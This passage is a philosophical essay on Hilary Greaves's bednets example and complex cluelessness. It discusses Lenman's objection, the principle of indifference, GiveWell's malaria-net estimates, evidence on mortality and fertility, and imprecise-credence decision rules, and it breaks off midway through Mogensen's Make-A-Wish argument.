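# Greaves's bednets example and the problem of complex cluelessness

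## Unforeseeable consequences and the two kinds of cluelessness

The Against Malaria Foundation gives out free insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators have often ranked it among the most cost-effective charities, mainly because the nets keep young children alive. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asked whether a donor can know that giving to it does good overall. Children who survive change the size of later populations. There are reasonable arguments that this is good and that it is bad, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves called the donor's position complex cluelessness, where cluelessness means having no adequate basis for judging which of two acts has the better total consequences.

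### Lenman's argument

Her paper answers an older worry about consequentialism, the view that an act's moral status depends entirely on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. All consequences count, for the rest of time, and people can foresee very few of them. James Lenman made this into an objection in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). *The Cluelessness Objection* (Chappell 2023) retells one of Lenman's cases, in which a doctor many centuries ago saves the life of a pregnant woman. This looks like a plainly good deed, but the woman turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

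The doctor's bad luck is less unusual than it seems. Saving a life, taking one or having a child changes who exists later, and those new people act and have children too, so the effects multiply in ways nobody can trace. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out the argument against consequentialism in nine steps. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, and the foreseeable ones are a tiny share of the total, then it is nearly impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since it is in fact easy to tell, the argument concludes that consequentialism must be false. Chappell's reconstruction relies instead on the premise that a moral theory must be able to guide action, which he rejects. Suppose someone must pull a lever left or right and knows only that the fate of the world depends on the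 choice. That person is in a difficult position, but it would be odd to conclude that the fate of the world doesn't matter.

Greaves thinks the worry extends well beyond consequentialism, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. She illustrates it with a small act, helping an old lady across the road on the way home from work. For the rest of the day, both people are in slightly different places at any given moment than they would have been, so they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds, and those people do the same to others. Some of the people affected will conceive a child that day, and a shift of a few seconds is almost certain to change which sperm reaches the egg, and therefore which child they have. The consequences of helping the old lady then include everything this child does that the other child would not have done, as well as the lives of all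 the child's descendants.

### Ripples and cancellation

Greaves argues that we can't dismiss unforeseeable consequences by assuming that remote effects fade. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that they do, and J. J. C. Smart in 1973 compared them to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. Greaves replies that the old lady case refutes this. The difference between one child's whole life and another's usually matters far more, for better or worse, than one assisted crossing, and the number of people whose identity depends on the crossing grows with each generation.

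Another answer is that the effects are large but the good and bad ones can be expected to cancel. In a simple model, though, their total tends to move further from zero as the effects accumulate. Suppose that each unforeseeable effect of helping makes the world one unit better or one unit worse, with equal chances and independently of the others. The running total is then a random walk, like the path of someone who tosses a coin before every step to choose between left and right. The average position after *n* steps is zero, which is presumably why cancellation sounds reasonable. But every step has a square of 1, so the average squared distance from zero after *n* steps is *n*, and the typical distance grows with the square root of *n*. For large *n* the expected distance is close to √(2*n*/π), or about 8 after 100 steps, 80 after 10,000 and 800 after a million.

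Now suppose the crossing itself is worth one unit. After 10,000 steps, the chance that the walk is exactly at zero is about 0.8 per cent. In the remaining cases the unforeseen effects outweigh the crossing and are equally likely to be good or bad, so helping has about a 50.4 per cent chance of being the better act. Greaves concludes more generally that nobody is entitled to a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) much above 50 per cent that one act will turn out better than another.

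The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2006 that cancellation is a good enough answer when the act is a big one. If we model unforeseeable effects as a random walk, this holds for a short walk, since 10,000 one-unit steps would almost never overturn an act worth 1,000 units. After 100 million steps, however, the expected distance from the start is about 8,000 units, and the same act turns out worse than the alternative in roughly 46 cases out of 100. The model is crude because real effects differ in size and depend on one another. But one person's deeds tend to be positively correlated, and effects linked in this way cancel less well than independent ones.

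### Better in fact and better in expectation

Greaves accepts that Lenman is right about actual consequences, but she denies that this matters much, because people can compare acts by their expected consequences instead. An act is better in fact than another if its consequences are better, and better in expectation if its expected value is higher. An act's expected value is the average of its possible values, each weighted by the agent's own credence, at the time of choosing, that it will result. Chappell gives an example in which the act that is better in expectation will probably be worse in fact. A 10 per cent chance of saving a million lives has a far higher expected value than saving one person for certain, but the certain rescue turns out better nine times out of ten.

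Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks that comparing acts by what would in fact follow faces even more serious problems than Lenman supposed. Suppose someone helps the old lady instead of going to the pub. Helping is in fact better only if some particular history would have followed the trip to the pub. But that history might depend on whether they entered the pub 17 or 18 milliseconds after a given second, and Hájek sees nothing that settles which it would have been. Even if God revealed that entering at the 17th millisecond leads to a golden age and at the 18th to a string of tyrants, nobody could time their entrance so precisely. Hájek calls this clumsiness, and recommends comparing acts by their expected values instead. He illustrates why this works better with a Galton board, an upright board studded with pegs through which balls bounce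 down into bins. Nobody can predict where a single ball will land, but if the balls start further to the left, the whole heap forms further to the left.

In the old lady example, one unforeseeable effect might be a murderous dictator in the 22nd century who does harm *D*. If he would arise whatever the walker does, or would not arise in either case, he makes no difference to the choice. Otherwise he arises only if the walker helps, or only if the walker goes straight home. Any causal story that leads from helping to the dictator has an exact and equally plausible counterpart that leads from going home to the dictator, so the walker gives both hypotheses the same credence, *p*. The first hypothesis lowers the expected value of helping, relative to going home, by *pD*, and the second raises it by the same amount. The total is −*pD* + *pD* = 0, however large *D* is.

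Every other unforeseeable effect of this kind also adds zero to the expected difference between the two acts, which leaves only the benefit of getting the old lady safely across the road. The person deciding whether to help needs only this difference. Calculating the expected value of either act alone would require forecasting the whole of history. The actual difference will almost certainly not be zero, just as a random walk has an average position of zero but is almost never there. Greaves calls cases like this "simple cluelessness". Each unforeseeable effect of one act could just as well follow from the other, so the possibilities offset each other in expectation.

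### The Principle of Indifference

Lenman anticipated this reply. The calculation depends on giving both hypotheses the same *p*, and the only ground for that is the Principle of Indifference, which says that possibilities the evidence does not distinguish should get equal probability. Greaves agrees that she needs some such rule. Without one, we could not fault a walker who was 90 per cent confident that helping, rather than going home, leads to the dictator, while admitting to having no reason for it.

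The principle of indifference contradicts itself. In the standard example, someone is about to take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf. The cover is either red or not red, which suggests a 1/2 chance that it is red. It is also either red, green, blue, yellow or some other colour, which suggests 1/5. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions, because indifference over one division of the possibilities conflicts with indifference over another. Restricting the principle to natural divisions might rule out both lists of colours, but some quantities have several natural divisions. If all anyone knows about a square is that its sides are shorter than 2 centimetres, the chance that they are shorter than 1 centimetre is 1/2 for someone who spreads credence evenly over lengths and 1/4 for someone who spreads it evenly over areas. Many philosophers, including Lenman, have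 concluded that the principle should be abandoned.

Greaves answers that the paradoxes refute only the unrestricted principle, since almost any true principle is a special case of some broader false one. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides is surely right to put the chance of heads at one half. She also points to medicine, where researchers who want to turn trial results into probabilities have to start from some prior assumption, and usually pick a "flat" one that favours no answer. Not every statistician thinks that trials are for producing such probabilities, but Greaves sides with the Bayesians, who do. She admits that she cannot state the correct restricted principle, but claims that people can recognise some good cases without it, including that of the old lady.

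This is an appeal to intuition, though I think it can be backed up a little. We can see why the bookshelf trick fails here without an outside rule.

The paradox depends on splitting one side of a division more finely than the other, as when "not red" is divided into green, blue and yellow while "red" stays whole. In the dictator case, every story on one side has a counterpart on the other, so any finer division that treats the acts alike still leaves the two sides equal. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, is on the same side of the dispute but more pessimistic. Mason holds that nobody can defend the principle independently, but that practical rationality as a whole would collapse without it, so its weakness is not a special problem for consequentialists. Hájek doubts Greaves's use of indifference even in the simple cases.

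Lenman has a further objection, which applies even if the appeal to indifference is legitimate. He says that the reason to save a life is very weak because it is only a drop in the ocean next to the immense unseen stakes. Chappell replies that the size of the drop is what matters, and a life is worth as much as it was before anyone thought about the distant future. This seems right, because adding the same unknown quantity to both sides of a comparison does not shrink the difference between them.

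### When the reasons do not mirror each other

In the bednets case Greaves thinks that no version of indifference will do. She describes such cases by three conditions on a choice between two acts, A1 and A2:

- **CC1:** Some reasons suggest that A1 has a systematic tendency to lead to much better unforeseeable consequences than A2.
- **CC2:** Other reasons suggest the reverse, that A2 has a systematic tendency to turn out much better than A1.
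- **CC3:** There is no clear way to weigh the first set of reasons against the second.

Greaves calls an effect "foreseeable" if people can predict it with fair confidence, or if they have clear overall reason to think it more likely on one act than on the other, however improbable it is. People can therefore have plenty of evidence about an unforeseeable effect, because that evidence may support conflicting conclusions.

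Greaves contrasts two pairs of arguments. In the first, moving a hand to the left might disturb the air, set off a hurricane in Bangladesh and lead, through a political uprising, to democratic reforms, but keeping the hand still might do exactly the same. The second pair, that the world has too many people and that it has too few, lacks this symmetry. These arguments rest on different facts and values, and someone who finds both inconclusive has no rule that requires them to settle on fifty-fifty. Greaves tentatively represents this person's uncertainty with imprecise credences, a set of probability functions instead of a single one.

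Decisions outside charity can also meet all three conditions, such as a government's decision about whether to go to war or a couple's decision about whether to have children. The problem feels most galling in charity because the whole point of the gift is to do good.

### Does the old lady case stay simple?

If the conditions are that easy to meet, the case of the old lady may meet them too. Passers-by who see the walker help her might become a little more inclined to help others, and their example might spread in turn. That is a reason to expect helping to have better distant consequences, and no equally plausible reason mirrors it, since hardly anyone becomes crueller from watching a kindness. There are also reasons on the other side, because kinder people may give more to charities that save lives, which brings back the unsettled question about population. In *The Cluelessness Objection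 Revisited* (Yim 2019), the old lady tells her grandchildren about the kind stranger, and they grow up more charitable and more sympathetic to effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. Yim concludes that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, concedes part of this. Helping the old lady does raise the probability of having befriended her five years later, or of having fallen in love with her son. Exact equality of probabilities is therefore too strict a test, so he proposes a looser one, on which a case is simple if there is no reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of either act would systematically tend to be substantially better. Whether the old lady's case passes depends on what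 counts as "substantially" better. The chance that one good deed shifts a whole society's habits is minute, but so much might follow from such a shift that it is not obvious whether its expected value is smaller than the small good of helping one person cross the road. The objection does not remove the difference between a hand movement and a bednet, but it suggests that cases lie along a scale, with the old lady further from the simple end than Greaves supposed.

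Friederich also borrows a distinction from the philosophers David Lewis and James Woodward to explain what usually puts a case at one end or the other. A causal link is insensitive if it would hold under many different background conditions, as when pressing a switch lights a lamp regardless of the weather or people's moods. It is sensitive if small changes in the background would break it. Suppose the disturbance in the traffic leads two people to meet and have a son, Max. Max would not have existed without the help at the crossing, but he also would not have existed without countless other details of that day's traffic. Friederich thinks it is arbitrary to single out the helper as the cause of Max's existence, and he concludes that people are not ethically responsible for effects this sensitive.

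Simple cluelessness, on his account, typically concerns sensitive effects. When people have reasons to expect good or bad results from an act, they usually have some idea of how those results would come about. That requires causal links that would still hold if the circumstances were slightly different. The couple thinking about children, for example, can look at what parenthood has done for other couples, such as giving them a stronger sense of purpose or worries about money. The distinction between sensitive and insensitive effects also helps with Yim's objection, because it applies to each effect separately. A single act of help may lead to Max by a sensitive route and to kinder grandchildren by a somewhat insensitive one, so people can face simple cluelessness about one effect of the act and complex cluelessness about the other.

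Friederich says "typically" because he has found an exception. Alice is hurrying to catch a boat when she comes to a fork with no signpost and nothing else to tell the two roads apart. Her choice of road will determine, quite insensitively, whether she reaches the harbour in time. Yet her cluelessness is simple, because her evidence is symmetric and gives her no reason to prefer either road. Such symmetry usually accompanies sensitive causes, but it can occur without them. Friederich admits that the case is artificial, since Alice must have no competing reasons at all. If she noticed fresh cart tracks on one road and gulls circling over the other, she would have a reason to take each and no obvious way to weigh them.

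## The bednets example: how saving a child could have unknown net value

Researchers know a good deal about the early links in the bednets case. The most detailed account is *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many effective altruists rely on. In Uganda, it costs about $22 for one more child under five to sleep under a net, after allowing for nets that go unused and the many used by older children and adults. A donation of $1 million therefore reaches about 45,000 young children. Each net works for about two years, so the donation provides some 89,000 child-years of protection. Without nets, malaria and the illnesses it makes more dangerous would kill about 0.64 per cent of these children every year, and sleeping under a net cuts that risk by 51 per cent. Multiplying these three figures gives roughly 290 deaths averted, at about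 $3,400 each. Further adjustments, mainly for the chance that someone else would have paid for the nets, raise the cost to about $5,000.

Greaves's doubts are about what follows if the child survives. The population then has one more person for perhaps 60 years, and that person may have children. But when fewer children die, parents may also choose to have fewer children. In lecture slides on the argument, Greaves put the child's own gain at about 60 quality-adjusted life-years, the equivalent of 60 years in full health. She thought the knock-on effects would almost certainly be larger in total, but did not know whether they would be good or bad.

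### What GiveWell counts

In a talk in October 2020, Greaves compared two of GiveWell's analyses of the Against Malaria Foundation. The 2012 version covered little except deaths averted among children under five. By 2020 GiveWell had added non-fatal malaria, stillbirths, other diseases that nets prevent and savings on treatment. It had also added effects that count against nets. People lose some of their immunity to malaria when they catch it less often, and mosquitoes become resistant to the insecticide.

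The 2023 report includes effects further in the future. For Uganda, GiveWell attributes 59 per cent of the main benefits to lower mortality among under-fives, 9 per cent to lower mortality among people aged five and over, and 32 per cent to higher earnings in adulthood. The earnings estimate comes from two studies of 20th-century campaigns to eradicate malaria, one in the Americas and one in India. Both compared people born before and after a campaign, in areas that malaria had affected to different degrees. GiveWell cuts their combined result by 70 per cent because the evidence is old and not randomised and shows gains only for men. After a small further cut, it assumes that each childhood case averted raises income by 0.6 per cent over 40 years of work. Some of the benefits it counts are therefore half a century away, though GiveWell says it is nervous about giving such speculative effects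 so much weight.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives a cost of $5,500 per life saved. This is an average for the money GiveWell directed to the foundation in 2022–2024, at about $6 a net. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) quotes a 2018 GiveWell estimate of just under $4,500 for saving a child under five.

In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death averted (*Against Malaria Foundation*, 2026). The grant will buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional. Without it, the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programmes, would have bought some nets itself with money it can now spend on delivery. According to GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, a recent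 national survey showed that infections fell by about as much as GiveWell had predicted for earlier campaigns.

Greaves applauds this kind of work but thinks it only slightly shifts the boundary between what people know and what they are clueless about. Even the most complicated analysis would leave out almost everything about population size in later generations, and nobody can run a trial that lasts a century. She thinks that if humanity has thousands of generations ahead of it, one child's extra 60 years are extremely unlikely to outweigh the expected effects on all those generations. She cannot tell whether those effects are good, because saving a child might raise or lower the later population, and a larger population might be better or worse.

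### Does saving children make the population grow?

Roodman's *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility* (2014), written for GiveWell, reviews the evidence on how saving lives affects births. The key number is how many births parents forgo for each death averted. If it is one, saving children does not change the size of the population. If it is higher, the population ends up smaller, and if it is lower, the population ends up larger.

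Long-run trends suggest that saving a child prevents well over one birth, but they don't isolate this effect. Between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, births per woman in developing countries fell by 3.4, from 6.1 to 2.7, while the average number of children a woman lost before they reached 15 fell by 1.6. If the fall in deaths had caused the entire fall in births, each child saved would have prevented about two births. But schooling, contraception and economic growth also reduced births, and causation runs the other way too, since a woman who has fewer children has fewer to lose.

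Several economists have tried to isolate the effect of mortality on births by comparing countries. T. Paul Schultz did this in 1997 using differences in how much people eat, assuming that food affects births only by affecting deaths. His result implies more than five fewer births for each child saved. Two later teams used how well a country's climate and terrain suit malaria, and their results imply two and three fewer births. Roodman finds such large effects hard to believe. Malarial countries tend to be tropical and poor, and they differ from other countries in many ways that could affect family size. A study of changes within 70 countries since 1870 implies two to four fewer births in the long run, but Roodman doubts that it separates cause from correlation either.

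The numbers are smaller in studies that look at what happens after deaths rise or fall. In 20 mostly rich countries during the 20th century, an unexpected fall in the death rate preceded a fall in the birth rate about 80 per cent as large, spread over a generation. Roodman calculates from a study of about 7,300 mothers in Uttar Pradesh, one of India's poorest states, that families had between 0.37 and 0.52 extra births for each baby that died in its first month. An unfinished three-page paper on 43,000 women in northern Ghana reports that a child's death made no difference to whether the mother had another child.

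Part of this pattern is biological. Breastfeeding delays the return of fertility, so a mother whose baby dies can conceive again sooner. Parents who want a certain number of children may also choose to replace one who dies. In rural Bangladesh, a newborn's death multiplied the mother's chance of conceiving in a given month by about 60, while the death of an older child, which does not interrupt breastfeeding, multiplied it by about 6. Malaria control can also raise births directly, because the disease endangers pregnancies. Births rose in Sri Lanka after the country nearly eradicated malaria in the late 1940s, and Roodman thinks this was most likely because more pregnancies ended in a live birth.

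He concludes that where women have about two children each, saving a child averts nearly one birth and hardly changes the population. In countries such as Niger and Mali, where couples appeared to do little to limit births, he thinks saving a child more plausibly averts between a third and a half of a birth. He also says that none of the studies is both relevant to the question and beyond challenge.

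Mogensen lists many of the same studies as conflicting evidence, and adds that the Gates Foundation expects saving children to reduce population size. He thinks it is hard to draw firm conclusions because the studies differ so much in design. But the evidence looks less evenly balanced when the studies are sorted by method. Every estimate of more than one birth averted per child saved comes from national statistics, where hidden differences or trends could produce such a result. The household studies that yield a number all find less than one. A donor therefore has some reason to expect that nets in high-fertility countries will increase the population modestly, at least for a generation. If all 67,000 people whom GiveWell expects to save in the Congo were children, Roodman's figures for Niger and Mali would imply roughly 33,500 to 45,000 more people. There is little evidence about later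 generations. Roodman expects the remaining high-fertility countries to move to smaller families eventually, but none of the studies he reviews measures how many descendants the surviving children have.

### Would more people be better?

The most familiar worries about population growth concern resources and the environment. In the 1960s and 1970s, Paul Ehrlich and others predicted disasters that largely failed to happen, but Mogensen notes that the concern has returned. In 2007 a British parliamentary group warned that the UN's development goals were "difficult or impossible to achieve" given how fast the populations of the poorest countries were growing. More people also put more pressure on wild animals and their habitats.

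On the other side, more people have more ideas. If everyone is equally likely to invent something useful, twice as many people will invent twice as much, and each invention can benefit the whole population. Michael Kremer found in 1993 that larger populations coincided with more technical innovation over long stretches of history. Ester Boserup argued that when European populations outgrew their food supply, the shortage drove people to find better ways of producing food. When GiveWell published Roodman's review, it also warned against assuming that faster population growth means lower living standards.

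Even if we knew exactly how population growth affects living standards, we would still need to know whether an extra life worth living is good in itself. People who worry about overpopulation often seem to judge populations by their average welfare. Mogensen points out that this leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 10. Adding one person whose life contains only suffering, with a welfare of −5, lowers the average to about 9.9. Adding 50 people with decent lives, each with a welfare of 5, lowers it to about 8.3. Anyone who ranks populations by their average must therefore prefer adding the one person who suffers to adding the 50 with decent lives. If total welfare matters instead, a larger population can be better even when its members are somewhat worse off.

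The largest stakes come from the risk of human extinction. A larger population might damage the environment more and change the pace of technological progress, with unclear effects on that risk. Mogensen cites a 2013 calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that figure, one chance in 10 quadrillion of preventing extinction is worth as much as saving one child. Nobody can say whether a donation for bednets raises or lowers the risk by that much. Bostrom's figure depends on the assumptions that a vast future population is possible and that every life in it counts fully. Someone who rejects those assumptions can give extinction much less weight, but would still have to settle the other disputes about population.

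### How the two uncertainties combine

An example with invented numbers shows why the balance of these arguments matters so much. Suppose a donation has a direct benefit of 1, a 0.7 chance of raising the population, and a 0.3 chance of lowering it. A rise in population has a probability *r* of being good, in which case it is worth 100. Otherwise it is worth −100. A fall has the opposite value to a rise.

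The expected value of a rise is 100*r* − 100(1 − *r*), or 100(2*r* − 1), and the expected value of a fall is the same number with its sign reversed. If the direction of the change is independent of whether a rise would be good, the expected value of the whole donation is:

1 + 0.7 × 100(2*r* − 1) − 0.3 × 100(2*r* − 1) = 1 + 40(2*r* − 1)

This comes to +9 if *r* is 0.6 and −7 if *r* is 0.4. The donation breaks even at *r* = 0.4875, or at 0.49875 if the long-run stakes were 1,000 instead of 100. It is hard to see how a donor could use the arguments about innovation, the environment and the value of extra lives to decide whether 0.4 or 0.6 is the better estimate, let alone to estimate *r* that precisely.

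If *r* is exactly 0.5, the population effects cancel out and the donation is worth 1, the same as if the donor had ignored them. Not knowing whether more people would be good isn't enough reason to choose this value. The evidence on each side would also have to be symmetric, and the argument about innovation is too different from the argument about wildlife for that.

The problem of multiple partitions also recurs here. Someone might divide the possibilities into "good because of new technology", "good because of the extra lives" and "bad because of the environment". If all three were equally likely, *r* would be two thirds and the donation would be worth about +14. If the partition instead had one way for growth to be good and two ways for it to be bad, all equally likely, *r* would be one third and the donation would be worth about −12.

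Even a well-founded *r* of 0.5 would not be enough if the two uncertainties are linked. Roodman's review suggests one way they could be. Saving children seems to increase the population most where families are already large, and further growth may do the most harm in those places. If *r* is still 0.5, but the chance of a rise is 0.8 when a rise would be bad and only 0.6 when it would be good, the overall chance of a rise is still 0.7. But the expected value is now 1 + 100 × (0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6), or −19. Swapping the 0.8 and the 0.6 makes it +21.

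### Harms that researchers can study

Nets might also do harm in ways unrelated to population. Greaves mentions a worry Emily Clough raised in 2015 that if outsiders pay for frontline health services, governments in poor countries may do less to provide good health care, and their citizens may do less to demand it.

GiveWell's estimates account for a related problem, the displacement of other funding. In the 2023 report, GiveWell estimates a 20 to 60 per cent chance, depending on the place, that other funders would have replaced its money for nets, and it lowers its estimate of the benefits to reflect this. GiveWell also says it does not know how others will react to the 2026 grant, which will make it the source of about two thirds of the money for net campaigns in the Congo. None of this accounts for the loss of political pressure that worries Clough. National malaria programmes usually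 run the campaigns, which may help by keeping governments involved, but this does not show that voters still hold governments to account.

Friederich thinks that donors can meet such worries by taking them one at a time. If a harm tends to occur wherever a charity works, researchers can look for it. GiveWell has already checked whether the foundation's nets breed resistant mosquitoes, damage local markets for nets, cause unequal treatment within communities or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. Researchers could investigate Clough's worry in the same way, by comparing health budgets and political activity in places that received more or less outside help.

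Friederich also considers the fear that saving lives in poor countries will lead to ecological collapse. William Vogt predicted something like this in 1948, as did Ehrlich in 1968. Since then life expectancy has risen, child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen, and catastrophes on the predicted scale have not occurred, largely thanks to better farming technology. Friederich accepts that milder versions of the fear may still be defensible, but he thinks donors can study decades of evidence and act on their considered view. He sets aside harms that depend on a long run of coincidences, such as a rescued child growing up to be a brutal military leader, as cases of simple cluelessness.

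This is a good answer to concerns about harms that would show up within a few decades, but it is much less convincing for effects on population over many generations. In the decades after Vogt and Ehrlich wrote, growth did not bring the collapse they predicted, but this leaves open whether the world would have been better with fewer people, whether extra lives are good in themselves, and how growth affects the risk of extinction. Researchers also cannot check for a harm that would appear only after several centuries.

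Friederich could reply that effects so remote must depend on coincidences, and so belong in the same category as the military leader example. This is plausible for who will exist, but how many people will exist might follow from a general tendency that does not depend on chance encounters. Suppose each generation of a rescued child's descendants is on average 0.8 times the size of the one before. Saving the child then adds five lives in total, including the child's own. If the ratio is 1, saving the child adds one person to every generation for as long as humanity lasts. If the ratio is 1.2, it adds about six people to the tenth generation.

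The effect might still fade if something else, such as the supply of land or the number of children couples want, eventually returns the population to the size it would have had anyway. Greaves's thousands of generations would then matter much less, at least for population size. Friederich would need evidence that this happens, but he offers none. Even when the ratio is 0.8, the four later lives would together last much longer than the rescued child's 60 years, so the donor would still need to know whether adding them was good.

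## Whether a donor can still rank the options

In the invented example, a donation for bednets is worth 1 + 40(2*r* − 1), where *r* is the probability that a larger population would be good, and not giving is worth 0. On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational person always has exact credences, though people with the same evidence may have different ones. A donor should therefore settle on a value for *r* and use it to decide. On this view, a donor who settles on 0.6 should give, because giving is worth +9, and a donor who settles on 0.4 should not, because giving is worth −7. Greaves explores other answers, but she says that this one may turn out to be correct.

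An Effective Altruism Forum post by ben.smith (2021), *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions*, describes how a donor could compare giving with not giving. The donor estimates how likely near-term births are to affect long-run population size, and how much each extra million people would raise the risk of extinction. But communities that lose fewer children may become more stable and better educated, which could lower that risk. The donor combines these estimates, once for giving and once for not giving, and picks the act with the higher expected value.

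In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, Greaves said that most people in this position feel they are making up the numbers in their estimates, and that the choice seems to depend on which numbers they make up. A donor who doesn't mind this, and who acts alone, can plausibly use the estimates anyway. But two such donors may work against each other, with one paying to increase the future population and the other paying to reduce it.

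### Fragile best guesses

Mogensen calls the orthodox answer the "Naïve Response" because he thinks it understates how deep the uncertainty is. Gregory Lewis defends exact credences against him in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. Lewis sees nothing falsely precise about giving a best guess and adding that it is very uncertain, and he points out that such guesses do well in forecasting.

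In December 2017 a forecasting site asked whether any EU country besides the UK would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries, but he put the chance at 10 per cent. The site uses Brier scores, which measure squared error, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5. Lewis scored 0.02 on this question and averages about 0.23 overall, while the median forecaster scores about 0.32 on the same questions. Someone whose credence in a referendum ranged from 5 to 60 per cent could not have said that an even-odds bet against one was better than no bet.

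Nobody can score guesses about the next thousand years. Lewis replies that forecasters also have to reason well beyond any track record, so the difference is one of degree. This is the weakest part of his case, because people who guess about the distant future never find out which habits of thought work, as forecasters do within months. Lewis himself quotes Philip Trammell's suggestion that guesses on a hard question are no better than chance until someone has thought about it for long enough, which might take thousandths of a second or thousands of years. The forecasting results suggest that this time is short for political questions over a year or so, but they are little evidence of how long it is for *r*. Part of *r* is also a question about value, such as whether extra lives are good in themselves, and no future event will settle that.

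Lewis agrees that the problem is deeper here, but he explains it without giving up exact credences. A credence is fragile if further thought would probably change it, and resilient if not. The walker's credence that helping the old lady leads to a dictator is resilient, because nobody could ever learn more about it. A donor who thinks about population for five minutes and settles on 0.5 might well say 0.6 after a month, and stopping after five minutes is a mistake because so much depends on the answer. On this account, complex cluelessness is having a fragile best guess about something that matters a great deal, with a reasonable prospect of improving it. Lewis concludes that effective altruists have put too much work into measuring the immediate effects of charities and too little into questions such as whether economic growth is good in the long run.

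Greaves finds a similar proposal by Amanda Askell plausible, but she told 80,000 Hours that a lifetime of gathering evidence would not settle some of these questions. Lewis says that if the questions did prove hopeless, he would treat them much like simple cluelessness and be roughly indifferent. That doesn't follow, because being unable to learn more doesn't create the symmetry of the old lady case. If a donor's best guess is 0.4 and more thought won't improve it, giving is still worth −7.

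### A range instead of a number

Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against imprecise credences but gives a good example of why people want them. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? Answers of 18, 54 and 91 per cent seem equally unfounded, and it is natural to give a range, such as 10 to 80 per cent.

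A range also behaves differently from a number when new evidence arrives. ben.smith quotes an example from Miriam Schoenfield, in which a detective has much conflicting evidence about whether Smith or Jones committed a crime and is no more confident of one than of the other. The evidence includes 68 eyewitnesses who say it was Smith. The detective then learns that there were 69. If the detective's credence in Smith's guilt had been exactly one half, it would now have to be slightly higher, and Smith would be the better person to accuse. Schoenfield thinks the detective may reasonably remain undecided, which suggests that the original attitude was not a credence of one half.

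A person's representor is the set of probability functions that represents their imprecise credences. Suppose the bednets donor's representor contains a function for every value of *r* from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected value of giving then ranges from −7 to +9 across these functions. Giving is better than not giving on every function with *r* above 0.4875 and worse on every one below it.

### Greaves's three rules

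"Maximise expected value" doesn't tell this donor what to do, because the functions disagree about which act has the higher expected value. Greaves considers three ways to extend the rule:

- On the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some one alternative has higher expected value on every function in the representor.
- On the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative has higher expected value on any function in the representor.
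- On the supervaluational rule, an act is determinately permissible if it passes the restrictive test, and determinately impermissible if every function ranks some alternative above it. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible.

The liberal rule permits both giving and not giving, since neither act is better on every function. The restrictive rule permits neither, since each is worse on some function. On the supervaluational rule, it is indeterminate whether giving is permissible, and likewise for not giving.

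Greaves wants a rule that explains why the donor's position feels so uncomfortable. Having to choose arbitrarily can't be the whole explanation. In the story of Buridan's ass, the ass starves because it finds no reason to prefer either of two equally good options, but most people in its position would pick one and feel fine. On the liberal rule, the donor's two acts have the same status, so the donor should be able to pick one just as comfortably. The restrictive rule puts the donor in a dilemma, but not the familiar kind in which every option involves something terrible, such as killing. If all that can be said about two acts is that both are impermissible, the donor might as well pick one at random.

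Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule is more promising. The donor wants to do what is permissible, but there is no settled fact about which act that is. The donor also can't relax on the ground that the acts have equal status, because on every value of *r* except the exact break-even point, one act is required and the other is forbidden. Greaves offers this only as a preliminary suggestion, and mentions that the philosopher Williams doubts that indeterminacy alone would produce the feeling.

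The liberal rule may be more defensible than Greaves allows. Adding a carrot to one of the ass's bales gives the ass a reason to choose that bale, but if the donation's value rises by 1, giving is worth between −6 and +10, and the donor still cannot tell whether it is better than not giving. Two options can both be permissible without being equally good. Mogensen's account reflects this by counting acts as equally good only if they have the same expected value on every function.

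Greaves and Mogensen use the name "liberal rule" for different rules. Greaves's liberal rule is what Mogensen calls the maximality rule. His own liberal rule is stricter and permits an act only if at least one function in the representor gives it the highest expected value. The two rules agree when there are only two options, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose the donor could also fund family planning, which has a direct benefit of 1 and exactly the opposite effect on population, so it is worth 1 − 40(2*r* − 1). For any value of *r*, either the bednets or family planning is worth at least 1, so not giving, which is worth 0, is never the best option. Mogensen's liberal rule therefore forbids not giving, while the maximality rule permits it because neither charity is better than not giving on every function.

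### Bednets or a day as Batman's sidekick

The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children in the United States, at an average cost of about $7,500. In 2013 it arranged for Miles Scott, a boy who had just finished treatment for leukaemia, to spend a day fighting crime in San Francisco beside an actor dressed as Batman. The philosopher Peter Singer objected that saving a life is better than making a wish come true, and the Against Malaria Foundation can save one for less than the average wish costs. Mogensen thinks Singer needs to add "all else being equal". His argument has five premises:

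1. The donor cares only about doing the most good, impartially considered.
2. Almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects.
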